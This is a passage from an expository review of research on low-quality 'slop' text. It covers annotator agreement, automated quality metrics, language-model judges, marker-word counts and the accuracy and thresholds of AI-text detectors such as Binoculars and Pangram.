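Shaib and colleagues also used regression to find out which codes predicted the overall verdict. Their regression estimated how much more likely the verdict became when a text had a particular code, with the other codes held constant.

In news articles, the significant predictors were density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias. In answers to search queries, the strongest were factuality and structure, which makes sense because someone who asks a question wants a correct and well-organized answer. Density and relevance didn't reach significance in these answers, possibly because 55 words leave little room for padding.

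The results also differ between copy-editors. In the news articles, density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted a verdict of slop for copy-editor 1, only density did for copy-editor 2, and no code was significant for copy-editor 3. The pooled result for news therefore doesn't describe how any one of them judged an article. It may still be useful for ranking faults, but a slop score built from it would average three quite different standards.

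The guide's wording could also have strengthened these links. Labellers were to decide whether a text was slop and, "if yes", highlight the faults, although a later note allowed for faults in texts that weren't slop. If anyone sometimes skipped the highlighting after answering "no", that alone would make the codes predict the verdict. A future study could avoid this by requiring a yes or no for every code on every text.

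### Why the same articles gave better agreement on origin

The news articles came from an experiment in which people had to say whether a machine wrote each one. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust …*, collected 150 human-written articles from American publications and had language models write a counterpart to each. The models received the original's title, subtitle and source, and a target length, so readers could not identify the machine-written articles by topic. Freelance readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, for $2 a text.

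Readers with chatbot experience were much better at spotting machine-generated articles. In the first batch, four readers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-generated articles and about 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-generated articles and 3% of the human-written ones, without training for the task or feedback.

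Only these five went on to the other batches. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, a machine-generated one that they judged to be human-written.

Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of them caught 93% of the machine-generated articles in the third batch, but only 17% in the fourth, when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. For the last batch, the researchers asked the five readers which clues they relied on and told the model to avoid those clues. The same reader then caught none of the 30 machine-generated articles. The vote stayed accurate because the other readers relied on different clues, such as how natural the quotations sounded or whether the details served a purpose.

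Two readers with the average success rates from the first batch would agree on about 90% of articles if they made their mistakes independently. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8, far higher than any kappa the copy-editors reached when labeling slop.

One reason for the gap is that whether a machine wrote a text has a right answer. An expert can decide after spotting two or three telltale habits, whereas someone judging quality has to weigh every fault against the article's merits. Known answers also let researchers find people who are good at the task. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, found that one was nearly perfect, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Researchers can't recruit slop experts this way because they have no known answers to show who is good at judging slop.

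These five readers show that this skill exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. The machine-generated articles also came from 2024 models, and newer models may produce fewer of the patterns that helped readers identify these articles.

Origin isn't always easier to judge than quality, either. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), people labelled Hindi texts for both. Kappa for several labellers was 0.54 on origin and 0.72 on fluency, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 on factuality. Those labellers may have had less practice at spotting machine-generated text. The results also suggest that people can agree quite well on quality when asked a narrower question than "Is this slop?"

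### What to do about disagreement

Discussion and examples help annotators agree, but James warns that high agreement can also come from oversimplified guidelines. Revising the guide until everyone agrees carries this risk. If the guide defined slop as any article over 800 words, kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would be useless for identifying slop.

Hiring more labellers works if each of them has at least some grasp of a shared standard. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates the reliability of an average over k people from the reliability r of one:

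reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The copy-editors' average kappa for news was about 0.07. If we use that as r, it would take about 33 copy-editors to reach a reliability of 0.7. If r were 0.3, six would be enough. Across all the shared texts, the average kappa was zero, and at that value no number of labellers would reach 0.7.

Cheaper labellers may also use language models to do the task. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. In a panel of ten, several sets of labels might then come from the same model, which would inflate agreement. Based on its own finding, the paper proposes checking how consistent labellers are when they repeat the task. If someone's labels are as stable as their boundaries, the labels may have come from a model.

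Labelling each fault separately makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Labellers can check whether an article contains a false statement, if they have time, but relevance and tone will probably stay harder to judge. Separate labels also let the researcher choose a threshold for slop afterwards, such as at least two serious faults, instead of leaving each labeller to invent one.

Graded scores help when people rank texts in the same order but draw the line in different places. If one person rates three articles 2, 3 and 4 for padding and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they give no article the same score but rank all three in the same order. A researcher can correct for one person being stricter. Graded scores would help less with the copy-editors if, as their figures suggest, they disagreed about which texts were bad.

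Disagreement between labellers is sometimes worth keeping. If two labellers out of three call a text slop, a dataset can record 0.67 rather than round it up to "slop". Keeping the disagreement also lets researchers look for groups of readers with different standards. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students labelled whether texts contained a story, with an overall kappa of 0.40. When the researchers sorted the students into two groups by how well they agreed, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Some increase was inevitable, because they had grouped together students who agreed. To show that the groups hold different views, they would have to find the same split on new texts.

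How much agreement is enough depends on the use. In the invented example of 100 texts, each labeller called 15% of the texts slop, but only 5 texts got that label from both. That might be acceptable for a survey of the web, which needs only the share of slop, as long as the report also gives the share that both labellers called slop (5%) and the share that at least one did (25%). A filter has to decide about each text. If it followed labeller A, it would delete 10 texts that labeller B wanted to keep and keep 10 that B wanted to delete.

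## Scoring low quality automatically

People would need about 360 million hours to read the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl at ten minutes a page. A web survey or a training filter therefore needs a program to replace human labellers, although the program can hardly agree with the labellers more than they agree with one another. The program can score individual faults and combine the scores, or use a language model to judge the text's quality.

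### A metric for each fault

Shaib and colleagues looked for an existing metric for each fault on their list. For density they chose surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. (Perplexity is average surprisal on a different scale.) Filler is easy to predict. After "in today's fast-paced modern", a model gives "world" a high probability, so the word adds little. But a text can be unexpected without being informative. A kettle guide that mistakenly gave the capacity as 17 litres instead of 1.7 would probably have a higher average surprisal.

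Repetition can be measured with the compression ratio, which is the size of a text divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy. A 10,000-byte article that shrinks to 4,000 bytes has a ratio of 2.5, while a more repetitive article of the same size that shrinks to 2,500 bytes has a ratio of 4. Longer texts usually compress better because they have more earlier text to point to, so the ratio is only useful for comparing texts of similar length. It also doesn't detect ideas repeated in different words.

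To find templated prose, a program tags each word with its part of speech and counts the sequences of tags that recur. "A quiet morning in the village" and "a bright lamp on the desk" share no content words, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun. The score is the number of recurring patterns per token. Recipes and weather forecasts would also score high, though their readers probably prefer them to follow a template.

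To estimate bias, the program uses a subjectivity word list to count words that usually express an opinion, such as "terrible" or "wonderful". This detects only half of what the bias code covers. A high count might point to a one-sided news report, but a film review with no opinion in it, which the code also covers, would have a low count.

For word complexity they used the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

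fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The labelling guide's example of unsuitable vocabulary is a 14-word sentence about phenolic compounds in a general gardening article. Nine of the words have three or more syllables, so the sentence's Gunning fog index is 0.4 × (14 + 64), or about 31 years of schooling. It would get the same score in a plant pathology journal, where the vocabulary would be suitable.

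Simple counts of words, sentences and paragraphs measure verbosity, and UniEval, a model that scores generated text, partly measures fluency. Relevance, coherence and tone have no reliable metric, which is a serious gap because they are three of the five codes that predicted a verdict of slop in news articles.

Even a metric that works as designed can be useless for ranking. *SlopBench* dropped the compression ratio after a pilot because it couldn't separate the models. It also tried MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity that is roughly how far a text runs before it starts reusing its words heavily. All 18 models scored higher than the human reference texts in all four kinds of writing, although repetitive machine prose ought to score low. Some of the gap may exist because the human tweets and chat messages were short. But in email, where the lengths were similar, the models still scored between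 107 and 150 and the human messages 101.5, so a filter that removed texts with low diversity would have removed the human emails first.

### How well the metrics predict a verdict

Shaib and colleagues then trained linear models to predict the copy-editors' verdicts from combinations of metrics. The October 2026 revision of their paper reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen slop text higher than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results were 0.64 ± 0.06 for logistic regression and 0.68 ± 0.09 for a method that first condenses the features into fewer dimensions, so the better model would rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

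Both results came from syntactic features alone, such as the mix of parts of speech and the depth of the parse tree, not from the metrics chosen to detect particular faults. The researchers suggest that people respond to syntax without being able to name what bothers them, which would explain why no expert listed it. That may be right, but the chosen metrics did best when the news articles were analyzed separately, so the advantage of syntax isn't well established.

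An earlier version of the paper evaluated its linear models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The models scored 0.52 and 0.55 on the two sets of texts. That is about twice what random scores would have given, which is 0.25 and 0.27, the shares of slop in the data. If someone used the models to decide which pages to delete, close to half of the deleted pages would be ones the copy-editors had no complaint about.

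The paper also tests a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to score texts. Developers can use these scores to train a language model. The Writing Quality Reward Model had learned from annotated paragraphs. Its scores had a correlation with the slop verdict of only 0.25 for news, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and 0.15 for answers to search queries. The correlation with the number of faulty spans was higher, at 0.48 for news and 0.19 for the answers, so the model may be better at detecting how many faults a text has than at predicting whether an editor will call it slop. The researchers gave the model the news articles one paragraph at a time, so it could not detect repetition between paragraphs.

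### Language models as judges

The other approach is to give a language model the labelling guide and ask whether a text is slop. Shaib and colleagues did this with three models current in 2025. The copy-editors called 34% of the same texts slop.

| Judge | Kappa with copy-editors | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
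| o3-mini | 0.03 | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Picking texts at random would give a precision of about 0.34, so GPT-5's 0.38 is only slightly better than chance. The copy-editors' kappas with one another were also close to zero, so these labels can't establish that GPT-5 is a worse judge of slop than a fourth copy-editor would have been. All three models were, however, far more lenient than the copy-editors.

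The models also had trouble finding the faulty passages. The paper gives conflicting figures for GPT-5, counted in characters: a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11 in its table, but 0.08 and 0.12 in its text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely changed the figures in the table, although the text reports a small improvement. By either precision figure, the copy-editors had left alone more than four-fifths of the text that GPT-5 marked.

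GPT-5 was much harsher when asked about one code at a time. It found low density in every news article and bias in 91% of them, while the human figures were 32% and 14%. The paper presents the test as somewhat encouraging because GPT-5 marked at least one span in 80% of articles and the copy-editors in 82%, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. (The 80% is hard to reconcile with finding low density in every article.) But this is about what chance would produce, since a random selection of articles would have a precision of 0.82.

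Training on the labels helped somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on their own annotations and a larger set of marked-up AI writing. It reached a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.22 in the paper's appendix (0.32 and 0.30 in the main table). Its precision was more than double that of GPT-5, a much larger model, but it still missed most of the marked text. Some of the gain may also come from learning these particular editors' habits, which would not help it match other people's labels.

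### Newer judges and their preference for machine prose

Newer models have not solved the problem, and several studies from 2026 suggest that automated judges favour machine-written text over expert writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write sections of academic papers and then judge them against the human experts' versions. The judges favoured the machine-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and the set-up. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but an automated judge, a Qwen model, gave those drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. A 400-point Elo lead means winning about ten comparisons in eleven, so a gap of 2,180 points means the judge almost never favoured the human draft.

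One possible cause is that judges reward text they can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human raters did. Its own experiments followed models through the stages of training that turn them into assistants, and found that this training made their writing more predictable but hardly changed how strongly they preferred predictable text when judging. If that holds more widely, the bias is already there after pretraining, and gentler assistant training wouldn't remove it.

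A judge that gives predictable text higher scores would be especially bad for measuring slop, because padding is predictable and would pass. *Aligning Autoresearch* points out that training a model on such a judge's scores would also make the model produce more slop.

To fix this, the researchers adjusted the judge's scoring rubric on a set of good human-written sections until it ranked them above machine-written ones. The adjusted rubric also ranked the human sections first on new papers. This is useful for training a writing assistant, but the procedure uses human origin as the label for quality, so the rubric may reflect any difference between the two kinds of text, including habits that don't harm the reader.

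Judges do better when they have something to check against. The judge in *LitReview Arena* had a correlation of 0.55 with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but did much worse on structure and on whether the evidence supported the claims. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with those of 36 people with a background in writing, and found that a high-quality reference text mattered more than any other part of the set-up, raising agreement by 36% in the task of writing a whole text. Researchers can supply a reference text for a set exercise, but crawled web pages don't come with one.

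Expert and lay readers can disagree about quality, so developers must also decide whose judgment the program should match. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers to compare human and machine passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers preferred the human version 82.7% of the time when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the machine version 62% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works. The lay readers preferred the machine versions in both conditions. A reward model trained on the lay readers' choices would have learned to favour the prompted prose that the writers usually rejected.

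Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much the choice of human raters can change a published result. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the rest of their group, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. Using a judge 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but didn't improve agreement with the crowdworkers. Anyone claiming that a slop detector "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans.

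### Measuring whole documents

Scores can work better in a narrow genre, where researchers know what a good text should contain. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines six measures for scientific papers. Three of them are the share of sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to, the share of sentences that mostly repeat earlier sections, and the share of citations that the text never relates to other work. The other three cover unsupported claims, cluttered method diagrams and results with no concrete example.

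The researchers paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems. The six measures together identified the AI-generated paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector that works from word probabilities. This tests for machine origin, but all the human papers had also been accepted at leading venues, so the measures could be responding to either difference.

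Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, provide better evidence that the scores capture quality. The scores separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so machine-generated text can hardly explain this result in the early years.

The measures stopped working when Oh and colleagues told a language model about the six patterns and asked it to revise a paper. The scores improved, but the reasoning stayed broken. For example, a model can mention Figure 3 in the conclusion for no reason. The researchers got better revisions by checking each change against the experiment's records, which closed 63% of the gap between AI and human papers that remained after the best ordinary revision. Website owners who learned how a quality filter worked could game it in the same way, and nobody has comparable records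 to check their pages against.

### Six beliefs about the web

Researchers have already used some of these metrics to test claims about the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of machine-generated and AI-edited text in each of 33 monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025, then tested whether six other measurements rose or fell with that share. Each measurement corresponded to a common belief, and about 300 American adults said whether they agreed with those beliefs.

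The last column of the table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the correlations with Fisher's z-transformation, the standard method.

| Belief about the spread of AI text | Adults who agreed | Monthly measurement | Correlation with AI share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 61% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Writing gets artificially cheerful | 72% | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
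| False information gets more common | 75% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | −0.50 to 0.16 |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | −0.44 to 0.23 |
| Texts get longer and say less | 61% | Compression ratio | −0.02 | −0.36 to 0.33 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83% | Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | −0.11 to 0.54 |

Only similarity of meaning and positive sentiment had a statistically significant link with the AI share. To measure similarity of meaning, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. They then averaged the cosine similarity of these lists, which is at most 1, over pairs of pages. The average was 0.070 for pages that the detector classified as machine-generated or AI-edited and 0.053 for other pages. The first figure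 is about a third higher, but both are close to zero, so two random pages from either group have little in common. Positive sentiment averaged 0.70 in the first group and 0.34 in the second.

These direct comparisons are more convincing than the monthly correlations, because the share of AI text grew over the period and would correlate with anything else that grew. They still don't isolate the effect of using a model. Sellers may use language models more than other people do, and marketing copy is cheerful and repetitive in subject whether a person or a model writes it. On Shaib and colleagues' list, cheerfulness is a fault only when it's wrong for the context.

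The four null results offer limited reassurance about the web, because the study has only 33 monthly data points. With that many points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten. The interval for stylistic similarity runs up to 0.54, which is higher than the correlation that the researchers accepted as evidence of shrinking ideas. Narrowing the margin to about ±0.1 would take roughly 387 months of data, or 32 years, which is hardly practical. Consecutive months also resemble each other, so 33 of them contain less information than 33 independent samples.

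The test of factual errors was also limited by its small sample. A language model extracted up to five claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. They therefore checked at most 1,250 claims, or about 38 a month. If 10% of claims on the web were false, chance alone would typically put a month's estimate off by about five percentage points.

The effect would be smaller than that. Suppose 10% of claims are false on human-written pages and 15% on machine-generated ones, which would be a large difference. As the machine-generated share rose from zero to a third, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 11.7%. A monthly average could easily hide that increase. Comparing the error rates of machine-generated and human-written pages directly, with several thousand claims, would be a much better test.

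The paper defines two of the other measurements inconsistently. It gives the compression ratio as original size over compressed size in one place and the reverse in another. Switching between them would flip the sign of the correlation, though this hardly matters when the correlation is only −0.02. It describes stylistic similarity both as a comparison of style embeddings and as the overlap between the sets of three-character sequences in two texts. Such sequences depend heavily on vocabulary, and therefore on the subject, so a page about kettles and a page about tax could share few of them even if both had the same bland voice.

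### Counting marker words

The proxy that takes the least compute is a list of expressions that models overuse. *Antislop* (2025) builds such lists by comparing how often an expression occurs in a model's output and in a corpus of human writing. If a word occurs 50 times per million words in the output and twice per million in the corpus, the model overuses it by a factor of 25. The project's settings then ban the most overused expressions: 920 single words in the first round, 300 two-word phrases that also occur in the human corpus, 200 two-word phrases that don't, and as many three-word phrases of each kind. Separate patterns detect sentences of the form "it's not x, it's y".

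Such a list depends on the model and the human corpus used to build it. *SlopBench* found that the typical 2026 model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did in any of the four kinds of writing it tested. Only em dashes showed a large gap between the model and people in all four. The benchmark's overall scores had no clear correlation with website visitors' votes on which of two texts was sloppier (−0.12, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.37), so the benchmark could be useless or moderately good.

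In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted uses of markers per 10,000 words on English-language pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Marker | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| AI-typical vocabulary | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

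The vocabulary list has 27 entries, including "delve" and "tapestry" but also "key", "essential" and "significant". These words were almost as common by early 2024 as they are now, and their use has fallen slightly since late 2025. Em dashes were no more common in late 2024 than at the start, but their use then more than doubled. The markers may reflect the style of whichever models were popular at the time.

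The choice of baseline matters here too. The early 2023 pages already had about 14 times as many em dashes per word as the most dash-heavy of *SlopBench*'s human corpora. Those corpora are emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages, whose writers mostly used the characters on their keyboards. Journalists and academics have always used em dashes, as Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge, so a count calibrated on emails would make a magazine look like slop.

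Pew's counts are good evidence that the style of the web is changing, and they fit with growing use of language models, but they don't show that the web is getting worse. Replacing every em dash on a page with a comma and every "crucial" with "important" would reduce the number of markers without making the page more accurate, relevant or concise.

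## Detecting that a text was machine-generated

Marker words can reveal a change in style across millions of pages, but they are weak evidence about any one page. Detectors are meant to judge individual texts. Some measure how well a language model can predict a text, and need no examples of machine writing. Others are classifiers trained on texts of known origin. Expert human readers can be very accurate too, but they can't read billions of pages.

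### Binoculars

Language models mostly write text that other language models can predict easily, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, explain that perplexity alone can miss machine-generated text when the prompt is unusual. If someone asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain words that rarely occur together. The detector sees the answer without the prompt, so the perplexity is high and the text looks human-written.

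The Binoculars detector compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity expected at each point in the text. It uses Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions.

1. At each position in the text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token.
2. From the Instruct model's probabilities, the program calculates the text's log-perplexity, which is the average surprise (negative log probability) of the tokens that actually came next.
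3. The program also works out how surprising the next token would have been on average if Falcon-7B had chosen it at random according to its own probabilities. The average of this over the whole text is the log of the cross-perplexity.
4. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity.

Suppose that a text begins "Fill the kettle with" and that only three words could come next.

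| Next word | Falcon-7B's probability | Instruct model's probability | Surprise (negative log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| tea | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| gravel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The expected surprise is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.93. If the next word is "water", the actual surprise is only about 0.4 times the expected one. If it is "gravel", the actual surprise is 2.5 times the expected one. (A real score averages both quantities over the whole text before dividing.)

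A score of 1 means the words were as surprising as random draws from Falcon-7B would have been. Human text averages about 1. Machine-generated text usually scores lower, probably because chatbots choose likely words more often than a random draw would. Hans and colleagues classify any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-generated. A paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for both human and machine text. But its expected surprise was also high, about 3.0, so it scored 0.73 and Binoculars classified it correctly.

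In those 2024 tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It also flagged three of 11 famous human texts, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. Models have seen such texts so often in training that they can predict them almost word for word. Hans and colleagues point out that flagging these texts may be acceptable in a plagiarism check but not when removing machine-generated pages from training data.

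### EditLens and other trained classifiers

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trains one. For each human text, a language model writes a counterpart of the same kind, called a "synthetic mirror". This pairing makes it harder for the classifier to use the topic as a shortcut. The company also looks for hard negatives, which are human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and trains on them.

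This produces a yes-or-no detector. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) wanted one that could grade how much a model had changed a person's text. They started with human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before 2022. Three language models then wrote counterparts to these texts and also revised the originals, following instructions from a list of 303 that ranged from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting.

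The researchers had both versions of each text, so they could measure the distance between them in two ways. One measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity in meaning. The other is the number of phrases in the revised text that have a close match in the original. EditLens learned to predict this distance from the revised text alone, since the original of a web page is rarely available.

The best versions estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of four levels of editing, then average the levels, weighted by those probabilities. If the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is about 0.43.

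The distance can be predicted without the original because AI editing leaves recognizable patterns in the text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" is 21 times as common. The distance is only a rough measure of editing, though. When three people judged which of two revisions had more AI edits, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.67 with the cosine measure counted as a fourth judge.

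EditLens classified texts in its own test set as human-written, AI-edited or machine-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was 0.904. This fell to 0.866 on emails, a genre absent from the training data, and to 0.850 on text from a model that was also absent from it.

Pangram Labs has publicly released smaller versions of its detector. One of them, Open Pangram, is built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The results above come from a version with 24 billion parameters, so they may overstate how well Open Pangram performs.

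### Setting a threshold

To decide which scores to flag, a researcher runs the detector on texts known to be human-written and picks a cut-off that wrongly flags an acceptable share of them. For a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 human texts, the cut-off goes between the tenth and eleventh most machine-like scores.

A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-generated ones. RAID, a 2024 benchmark, tests detectors on texts from many genres and models, mostly models from 2023. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that lowering Binoculars' false-positive rate on RAID from 5% to 1% raises the share of machine-generated texts it misses from 20% to 27%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-generated.

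| False-positive rate | Machine-generated pages flagged | Human-written pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 73 | 9 | 89% |

The stricter threshold misses seven more machine-generated pages but wrongly flags 36 fewer human-written ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged pages. Russell and colleagues note that the Binoculars developers recommend two thresholds, one for overall accuracy and one for few false positives.

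With a graded detector, the threshold also determines what a flag means. Thai and colleagues set the threshold for one version of EditLens at 0.039 to separate human text from text a model had generated or edited, and at 0.960 to separate fully machine-generated text from everything else. Two surveys could therefore run the same detector on the same pages with different thresholds and report very different shares of "AI text".

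### False positives on pages from before ChatGPT

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how detection thresholds perform outside the benchmark used to set them. They chose thresholds for Open Pangram and Binoculars that gave a 1% false-positive rate on the English human texts from EditLens, then ran both detectors on Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to December 2021.

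These pages make a good control because they are older than ChatGPT, and few people published text from earlier language models. Nearly every page that a detector flags must therefore be a false positive, so nobody has to label the pages to count the errors. The pages also come from the same archive as the ones researchers want to survey, and they contain the same kinds of menus, product listings and cookie notices, which a benchmark of tidy articles and reviews leaves out.

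| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors had error rates above 1% on English-only pages. Open Pangram did worse on long pages and .com sites, while Binoculars did worse on short pages and university sites. A survey that assumed a single error rate for either detector would therefore misestimate both the total and the differences between kinds of site.

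The 28.5% error on bilingual pages is by far the largest. Visokay and colleagues applied the English threshold to these pages, although it came from English texts alone. They also found that Open Pangram's false positives cluster on particular domains, which suggests that site templates trigger the detector rather than the writing.

Some of the flagged pages could in principle contain early machine-generated text. To check, the researchers ran Pangram 4, the company's paid detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is strong evidence that Open Pangram's flags were mistakes, except possibly on machine translations, which were already common before 2022. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from the detector's intended use, so Pangram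 4 may not be a good check on translated pages.

Old pages also can't show whether the false-positive rate has changed since they were written. Site templates are different now, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write more like it.

### Machine-generated text that detectors miss

Measuring sensitivity requires texts known to be machine-generated. Common Crawl doesn't label any, so Visokay and colleagues had to use benchmarks. On fully machine-generated English text, Open Pangram had a sensitivity of 0.899. But that figure included the EditLens test set, and Open Pangram was trained on the EditLens training set, which covers the same genres and mostly the same models. Without the EditLens test set, sensitivity fell to 0.725, which means Open Pangram missed more than one in four texts instead of about one in ten. Using the higher figure to correct a count of flagged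 pages would underestimate the machine-generated share by roughly 20%.

Even 0.725 may be too high or too low for the current web, since the remaining benchmarks consist largely of text from 2023 models. Open Pangram was trained on text from 2025 models, so it might detect recent text better than old text, but models have also changed a lot since then.

A detector can score well on a ranking measure and still miss many machine-generated texts. On RAID, Open Pangram had an area under the ROC curve of 0.939, compared with 0.871 for the next-best open detector. But at the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, it caught 72.0% of the machine-generated texts, slightly fewer than the 72.7% Binoculars caught.

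Open Pangram's sensitivity on non-English text was only 36.3%, and Binoculars' was 15.1%. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so many of them were detectable. The test set leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese, and more than half of the non-English pages in the survey were in languages that none of the researchers' validation sets covered. Open Pangram's 36.3% is therefore an average over a few languages and may be far off for any other language.

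Rewriting a machine-generated text can also lower the chance that a detector will flag it.

### When two detectors agree

Agreement between two detectors is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes for different reasons. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 2,891 machine-generated texts from RAID. For each pair of detectors, the table shows the number of texts both missed, calculated from the paper's figures, and the number expected if their misses were unrelated.

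| Pair of detectors | Both missed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram and Pangram 4 | about 290 | about 100 |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars | about 380 | about 220 |

Open Pangram and Pangram 4 come from the same company and may share training data or methods. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-generated texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. When both call a text human-written, the second verdict therefore adds much less evidence than one from an unrelated detector would. For this reason, the researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate for the web. Binoculars uses a completely different method, but its misses still overlapped with Open Pangram's, perhaps because some texts are hard for any detector.

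Open Pangram and Binoculars erred independently on human text. Both flagged the same 5,278 of the 1.77 million old pages that contained English, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Pangram 4 repeated none of Open Pangram's false flags on old pages. It should have repeated some if the two Pangram detectors had common weaknesses, so their shared maker doesn't undermine that check.

Detectors from different companies can disagree quite often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares an earlier Pangram detector with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had flagged. The two agreed on 88.2% of the articles (kappa = 0.76). GPTZero classified 108 of the 500 articles flagged by Pangram as human-written, but flagged only 10 of the other 500. Either Pangram wrongly flagged many articles or GPTZero missed many, but we can't tell which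 without knowing who wrote them.

### Text by a person and a model together

Texts that people write with a language model's help have no single correct label, unlike the texts discussed so far. Visokay and colleagues also tested detectors on 258 such essays and scientific texts from the AITDNA benchmark. The model had typically produced about three-quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

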